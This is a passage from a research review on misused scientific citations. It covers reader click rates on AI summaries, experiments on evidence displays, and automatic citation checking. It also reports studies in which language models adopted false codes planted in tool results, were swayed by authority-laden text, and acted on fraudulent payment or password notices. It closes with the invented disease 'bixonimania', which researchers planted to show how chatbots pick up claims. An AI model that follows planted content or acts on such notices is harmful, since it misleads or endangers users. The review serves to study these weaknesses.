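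One more group of the same size would not have settled whether the effect of links differs between the two labels. The reshuffling test implies a margin of error of about 0.08 points on the effect of links under one label, and therefore about 0.11 on the difference between labels, which is larger than the effect itself. Reducing that margin to half the effect would require nearly 5,000 people per group, even with everyone rating nine answers.

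A second gap is that neither experiment deliberately used a real paper on the right subject that fails to support the claim, such as the study of warmed immune cells cited for a claim about phone masts. In one experiment, the bad links led to pages about other people's questions, and in the other they were broken or irrelevant, so a reader who opened one could see the problem at once.

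## Do readers check the sources, and what helps them notice a misused one?

Few readers open the sources under a machine-written answer. In the best data from everyday use, people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI summary. Readers who look at the evidence reject more wrong answers, but researchers have mostly tested this with accurate sources or fairly obvious errors, and a misused paper is harder to spot. Showing the relevant passage next to a claim saves readers time, while a machine-written explanation can make them miss more errors.

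### Clicks outside the laboratory

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches. Of these searches, 18% produced an AI summary. On visits to pages with an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary 1% of the time and on an ordinary search result 8% of the time. They clicked on an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

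The 1% figure may be too low. The researchers could match clicks only to the first three links in each summary, and they reran the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. But even at three times that rate, people would have opened a cited source on only 3 visits in 100. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, also give people little reason to check, so the figure doesn't show how carefully people treat a summary about vaccines.

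Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After they allowed for the wording of the search and differences between people, pages with summaries still got fewer clicks. But Google doesn't show summaries at random, so this result doesn't establish whether the summaries caused the drop.

The research company SparkToro has newer figures for January to April 2026. Search Engine Land reports that AI summaries appeared on more than 20% of Google searches and click-through rates were nearly 60% lower when they did. Pew's figures imply a drop of about 47%, but the two used different data, so the larger drop doesn't show that people have become less likely to click. SparkToro also found that 68% of searches ended without a click, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*.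 That figure covers all searches, most of which had no AI summary.

Chatbot users seem to check sources more often when their task is to judge an answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but didn't mention references to them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, people used a chatbot to research a short essay and were told to look for credible information. They clicked on sources less than once each on average, whichever of the four designs they saw. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at a link's address for about one in ten answers.

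Yet when Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users, most said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in twenty still checks some of the time.

### Why opening a link often isn't enough

A reader can detect a fabricated citation by trying to open the link, because the paper doesn't exist. Noticing that a real paper is misused requires the reader to get past any paywall, find the relevant part, understand it and compare it with the claim's exact wording. The abstract is often free, but the important detail may be in the methods, like the name of the cell line in the chloroquine study.

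Some readers drop out at each step of checking a source. Suppose 12 readers in 100 open the link, which matches ChatGPT's click rate among the students. If half of them can read the full text, half of those find the right passage, and half of those recognise that it doesn't support the claim, only one or two readers in 100 notice the misuse. All 12 would notice a dead link. The proportions after the first are invented.

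Readers who search a source for a number from the claim may find it and wrongly conclude that the source supports the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of 53 unsupported claims, 47 gave a number that was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or credited a new model with the score of the model it was meant to beat. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that such mix-ups made up 81% of unsupported claims.

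Readers also can't judge an answer by how many links it has. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources did not predict whether their answers were accurate or grounded in those sources.

### When sources helped readers reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it listed three clickable sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

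| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Theta's wrong answers were popular because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when Theta gave no explanation, and by about 6 points when it did. The second figure is closer to everyday use, since chatbots normally explain their answers. With both sources and an explanation, about three quarters of participants still accepted the wrong answer.

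This result is compatible with the finding that links raise trust, because both effects appeared in this experiment. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer. For wrong answers without an explanation, sources raised that rating from 2.81 to 3.90, even though fewer people accepted the answer. The sources made the answer look better supported, but they also gave some readers the information they needed to reject it. The earlier experiments on links asked people how much they trusted an answer, which captures how well supported it looks much better than whether sources help readers reject it.

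Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so the clickers may have been more careful to begin with.

The experiment did not test misused sources. All the links led to real, relevant pages, and the information on them tended to be accurate. A page with population figures quickly answers the question about Brazil, but the paper on warmed cells doesn't state that phone masts are harmless. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta listed no sources, and a misused citation may remove that useful warning sign.

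Participants accepted Theta's wrong explanations less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%, against 83.3% for consistent ones). Readers can spot a contradiction without clicking on anything, but a text can misuse a paper without contradicting itself.

### Putting the evidence next to the claim

People look at evidence much more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would rely on an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking. Participants could open two evidence documents for each claim in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. Only three people never opened any. But they were all paid, and assessing the verdicts was their whole task, so ordinary readers would probably open fewer.

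Some participants also saw the system's reasons for its verdict or for its uncertainty. Neither kind of explanation changed how often they relied on the system. Overall, participants accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics, though a misused paper often contains many.

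Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of supplying evidence. Their 162 participants checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from popular-science articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the detail, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

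| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Details accepted | Wrong details caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Let c be the share of right details that people accepted and w the share of wrong details they caught. Then:

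- correct judgements = 0.7c + 0.3w
- details accepted = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6w − 0.3. For the full article, the difference is 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142, so w is about 0.74.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who saw the explanations accepted nearly all the right details and most of the wrong ones too. The researchers had told the model to justify each detail, so it often argued for errors. A checker told to look for errors might do better, but a chatbot that misuses a paper and then explains why the paper fits could mislead readers in the same way.

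The paragraphs were a good compromise for simple details. For details that summarized more of the article, such as the main finding, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over the paragraph group was not statistically significant. Misuse of a paper usually involves this kind of summary. The errors were also fairly blatant, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. When a claim distorts a paper more subtly, the paragraph that best matches its wording might seem to support it.

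In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people the calculation behind a claim. In their second experiment, 90 people rated ten statements about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong.

| Shown with the statement | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
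| Steps of the calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |
| Computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |

The steps seem very effective, but the display also marked each error in red, which could explain much of the difference. People who saw the code had enough information to find the errors but no marks to guide them, and their ratings averaged near the middle of the scale. Someone who opens a technical paper is in a similar position, with the information available but no errors marked.

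In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coloured marks on quotations with 26 creative professionals editing scripts about climate change. Green meant that a quotation closely matched the source, yellow that it partly matched and red that it barely did. Of the 84 quotations marked yellow or red, 79 were wrong. With the marks, people moved the mouse over citations about 21 times on average, up from about 3, and trusted the system more. But they opened sources only 2.58 times, up from 1.77, and this increase was not significant.

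A green mark means only that the words appear in the source. The sentence that anti-mask websites quoted from Long's review would get a green mark, even though the sites used it to support a false conclusion.

Other designs are meant to supply the missing context. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) lets readers expand a citation into an excerpt, then follow the excerpt's own citations to evidence in other papers. In a laboratory study, people who used it revised AI-written claims substantially better than people who asked a chatbot about papers, with similar effort.

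*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four ways of displaying sources on 372 people who wrote essays with a chatbot's help. As the number of citations rose, people who saw the sources in a sidebar scored higher on critical thinking than the others. But in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, a sidebar made people agree more with the claims they read about, so it may help readers think critically and also make them easier to persuade.

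### How automatic checking works

A program can take over the comparison that most readers never make. For the claim about phone masts, it would go through four steps.

| Step | Result for the phone-mast claim | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim | Phone masts destroy the immune system within weeks | The program drops "within weeks" and tests a weaker claim |
| Find the passage | Warmed cells in a dish divided more slowly for an hour | It can read only the abstract, or misses a limitation elsewhere in the paper |
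| Judge support | The passage does not support the claim | It treats a finding on the same topic as support |
| Flag the gap | The study did not involve masts or people, and the effect was brief | It gives a vague warning, or a convincing but wrong explanation |

Recent tools can detect misused sources well in small tests. *ScientistCrew* (2026) planted errors in a paper and ran its checking programs on it three times. One program caught every citation that had been redirected to the wrong paper, with no false alarms, and in most cases suggested a better source. In one planted error, a sentence about robust loss functions, a machine-learning technique, cited a paper on a related method called loss correction. A second program caught every planted claim that went beyond the paper's own evidence, and also flagged two unaltered claims.

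Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because the researchers knew what they had changed and real cases are often less clear-cut. Doctors nearly always agreed when the program Wu and colleagues used marked a medical statement as unsupported, but that doesn't show how many unsupported statements the program missed. Neither test shows how accurate such checks are for scientific claims in general.

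A program that checks citations can produce many false alarms even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose it checks 1,000 citations, of which 80 are misused, in line with the rate of major quotation errors in medical papers. If it catches 90% of the misused citations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces 72 correct warnings and 46 false ones. Almost four in ten warnings would be wrong, and readers might start to ignore all of them.

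Misuse is particularly hard to detect when a true quotation is used to support a false conclusion. The words quoted from Long's review do appear in it, so a program has to work out what the review compared to catch the misuse. Checking one paper at a time also can't show that a page has left out all the opposing research.

The results of Irons and colleagues suggest that when a program reports its verdict, it should show readers the passage as well as the explanation, so that they have a chance to notice when the program is wrong.

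### What publishers and platforms can do

Publishers can put a warning on papers that people often misuse. In 2017 the *New England Journal of Medicine* added a note to the 1980 letter on opioids, warning that authors had cited it uncritically as evidence that addiction was rare. A note like this reaches everyone who opens the page. It doesn't reach people who see only a quotation or a screenshot, which the low click rates suggest is most readers.

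Chatbots and social networks could check the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries, whenever they display a link to a paper, and show any retraction notice with the link. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes software for checking scientific manuscripts, points out that authors don't routinely look up the DOIs they cite in this database. The lookup would help with retracted papers, but most of the misused papers described earlier, including Long's review, have no flaws that would justify a retraction.

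Chatbot companies have the most control over how readers see sources. They could show the relevant passage beside each claim and check that the source supports the claim before displaying the answer. Google's Gemini already has a button to double-check some answers, which marks doubtful statements in red and accurate ones in green. But Gemini searches the web for evidence, which is different from checking whether the cited source supports the statement.

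On Telegram, most of these remedies depend on a separate tool or on the reader's own effort.

| Remedy | Result when tested on readers | Use on a Telegram post |
|---|---|---|
| Passage beside the claim | Faster checking, similar accuracy | Only if the poster or a separate tool adds it |
| Calculation with errors marked in red | Much lower ratings for wrong statements | Rarely, as few posts come with their data |
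| Coloured marks on quotations | More hovering, no clear rise in sources opened | Only through a separate tool |
| Exercise in thinking for oneself | Somewhat lower belief in false articles | Yes, readers can do it anywhere |
| Automatic check of support | Tested on planted errors, not on readers | Yes, if the reader submits the post and the paper |
| Warning or retraction notice on the paper's page | Not tested in these experiments | Yes, for readers who follow the link |

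A publisher can also reach some people who don't click. Messaging apps often preview a link using the title the website supplies, so a title that begins with "Retracted" can appear in the post itself. But the person posting can leave out the link or share a screenshot instead.

A tool that looks up retractions by DOI would miss most references on Telegram, because few posts include a DOI. It would first have to identify the paper each link leads to. If a post mentions only "a new study", someone has to find the paper before anyone can check it.

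## Are language models themselves swayed by citations in what they read?

Citations sometimes sway language models, depending on the task. In tests from 2024, adding scientific references to a web page did not make models more likely to adopt its answer, but models that graded answers tended to prefer ones that looked authoritative. Experiments in 2026 show that how a statement reaches a model can change the model's answer. None of these experiments tested real papers attached to claims they don't support.

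The question matters because chatbots read web pages and repeat what they find. Suppose a chatbot searches for the effects of phone masts and finds the post that cites the paper on warmed immune cells. It might write that research in a biology journal shows masts damage the immune system, and link to both the post and the paper. Someone who copies that sentence into an article may keep only the journal link. The article then becomes a second source for the claim, and it looks more reliable than the post because it cites only the journal.

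Models also grade the output of other models, and developers use some of these grades as rewards in training. If a grader gives higher marks to any answer with a citation, training on its grades could lead other models to add citations whether or not they support the claims.

### Reading web pages and grading answers

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected questions on which websites disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model two paragraphs from real pages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer using only that text. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the paragraph's answer. For example, if a paragraph was paired with five others and each pair was shown in both orders, there would be ten comparisons. If the model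 gave the paragraph's answer in six of them, its win rate would be 60%.

The researchers then had a model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Adding scientific references generally left the win rate unchanged or lowered it, compared with adding only "Thanks for reading!" as a control. Opening the paragraph with a sentence saying that it was about the question raised the win rate substantially. In these tests, which covered GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models, relevance seemed to affect the win rate far more than scientific style did.

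Research on models as judges suggests the opposite. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a judge compares two answers, then compares them again after a model has added an invented book citation to the worse one. An unbiased judge would make the same choice both times. In the paper's example, an answer claims that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites page 143 of a non-existent book on "The Art Of Decimal-Comparison". The test used 150 samples and six models.

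Ye and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Chen and others in which fabricated citations made model judges less accurate. Two surveys treat this as a known weakness. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) defines "authority bias" as a tendency to be swayed by references to books, websites or famous people. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists a preference for authoritative-looking answers among the biases that all model judges share.

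The two sets of results come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict.

| | Reading web pages | Grading answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Answer yes or no | Choose the better answer |
| What researchers added | Scientific references within a paragraph | An invented citation attached to an answer |
| Reported result | No gain for the paragraph | Invented citations can mislead the judge |

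A judge has to assess quality, and good answers often have references. A model that answers yes or no mainly has to work out which answer each text supports, and a reference helps little with that. The web paragraphs were also long, averaging about 365 words, and came without URLs or dates, so a model often couldn't tell a journal from a blog. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a weak guide to current systems.

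### Statements credited to *Nature*

In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues chose facts that a model had stated correctly in all 30 attempts. This is a different team from the one that tested coloured marks on quotations. They asked the model again after showing it distracting text credited to an anonymous user of a conspiracy forum, a popular technology blog, or "a biography published in the journal Nature and verified documents".

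The statements credited to *Nature* were true but concerned a wrong answer to the question. In one example, a model correctly answered that the song "Sexy Boy" by the band AIR featured on a film soundtrack. The researchers then gave it a statement, credited to *Nature*, that another AIR song, "Kelly Watch the Stars", had not won a particular Grammy. The statement was irrelevant to the soundtrack, but the model changed its answer to "Kelly Watch the Stars". A separate version of the test used false statements, which the researchers credited to "verified records" instead of a journal.

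Qwen3-30B was less accurate when the distracting text came from the blog or *Nature* than when it came from the forum. The paper gives the size of this difference only in a chart. The forum version also stated that the user had provided no sources, so some of the difference could come from that warning rather than from the source itself.

The models resisted false claims better when they knew related facts. The researchers asked about eight further questions per fact, such as whether a song was on a particular album, and ranked the facts by how reliably the model answered these questions. In the tests that varied the source, accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 75% and 80% for the bottom 35% of facts, and to between 85% and 88% for the top 35%. These ranges cover Qwen2.5-32B, two versions of Qwen3-30B and OLMo-2-32B. A model may therefore be more likely to accept a false claim about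 an obscure subject than about a familiar one.

Asking the standard Qwen3 model to reconsider its answer raised accuracy on the bottom group from 75.2% to 84.1%. Asking it to reason before answering lowered accuracy to 59.3%, so more reasoning doesn't always protect a model from a distracting source.

### Does a search result carry more weight than plain text?

When a model uses a search engine or database, it receives the reply as a "tool result", which is formatted differently from the user's messages. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested in August whether this format makes a false claim more persuasive. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of an invented item or say it lacked enough information. The table shows how often it gave a false code that Bronder had planted.

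| Experiment | Where the false code appeared | Times the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | An earlier statement by the model | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | An earlier statement by the model | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | A tool result announced by the user | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text announced by the user | 60 of 60 |

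In the third experiment, the user told the model in advance to inspect both a tool result and a plain-text record, and the plain text swayed the model just as much. The model may simply have followed whichever text the task told it to use, rather than giving tool results special authority, as the first two experiments suggest. The exact percentages mean little, because the rate for tool results halved between the first two experiments, which took place four days apart.

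The "unchecked" label did not reduce the model's use of false codes. It may even have done harm, because when the record was correct, the model gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials with the label, compared with 11 of 12 without it. The labelled version also added nine other fields, so the label may not be the cause of the drop.

This experiment tested one model on one artificial task, and the records contained no citations. The model had no evidence that the planted codes were false, so using them was not necessarily gullible. In a separate run, Bronder gave it a tool that returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never repeated a false code. A chatbot that checks a claim on the open web may instead find copies of the same falsehood.

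### Doubting a claim and acting on it anyway

In *Beyond Belief* (October 2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of texts from 1 to 7. Three models rated genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher than text written by other models. The gap between archived news and claims that fact-checkers had found false was 2.09 to 2.43 points.

Two people checked 150 of the machine-written texts and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading. They found none that they could show to be false, so it was reasonable to rate most of these texts as credible. The models' ratings are therefore weak evidence that they are much worse at spotting machine-written falsehoods. The archived comparison also used different sources and a partly different set of models.

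For a second test, the researchers used 196 false notices generated by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The notices asked the reader, for example, to make a payment or disclose a password. Five other models each rated a notice, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools.

| Model | Acted on false notices | Acted on notices it had rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% |
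| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% |

A low rating was therefore poor protection against harmful actions. When the researchers left out the rating step, harmful actions rose by another 15 percentage points on average. Warning Gemini beforehand cut its harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

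These notices concerned fictional organisations, and the test did not vary citations. Still, Wan and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that models' ratings of how convincing they found each paragraph hardly predicted which one they followed. Asking a chatbot whether it trusts a source is a weak test of whether it will repeat the source's claims.

### How an invented disease entered a medical journal

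In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show students how information enters language models. The team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, and chatbots soon described the condition as real.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which strongly hinted that it existed. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that when she described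 only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as allergies and conjunctivitis, then bixonimania after she ruled those out.

The invented finding then reached a journal, *Cureus*, which in November 2024 published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The study calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint.

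| Date | Step | Check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A blog post names the disease | None, since anyone can publish a blog |
| April and May 2024 | A server posts two preprints | A staff member reads the methods |
| From April 2024 | Chatbots describe the disease as real | The chatbot looks for a source independent of the planted pages |
| November 2024 | A journal article cites the second preprint | An author, reviewer or editor opens the reference |
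| After publication | Chatbots can find the disease in a peer-reviewed journal | The chatbot traces the claim back to the preprint |

Opening the cited paper would have been the easiest way to keep the fake disease out of the journal. The methods section of *Bixonimania* (2024) says the study recruited "Fifty made-up individuals", and the paper thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" for funding its work in "advanced trickery". It also describes a pink tint on the eyelids, whereas Banchhor and colleagues define the condition they studied as brown or dark brown.

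Most automatic checks would have missed the problem. The preprint existed, nobody had withdrawn it yet, and it claimed a link between the disease and blue light, so it supported most of the sentence that cited it. The fault lay in the source itself, so this was not a misused citation in the usual sense. The article did, however, change the abstract's statement that further research on the mechanism "is warranted" to say that it "is underway".

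*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The preprint server acted on 10 April. Its notice on Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), a preprint with fictional authors, gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

Two steps in this loop remain unproven. Banchhor and colleagues don't explain how they found the preprint, so they may have found it through a chatbot or an ordinary search. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the journal citation made models treat the disease as more real, which is plausible, but she did not report comparing their answers before and after the article appeared.

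It is also unclear whether the preprints' scientific appearance influenced the chatbots. The first preprint appeared on 26 April 2024, so the chatbot answers from that month may have relied only on the blog posts. Almost any page that uses a newly invented word is highly relevant, and no other page exists yet to contradict it.
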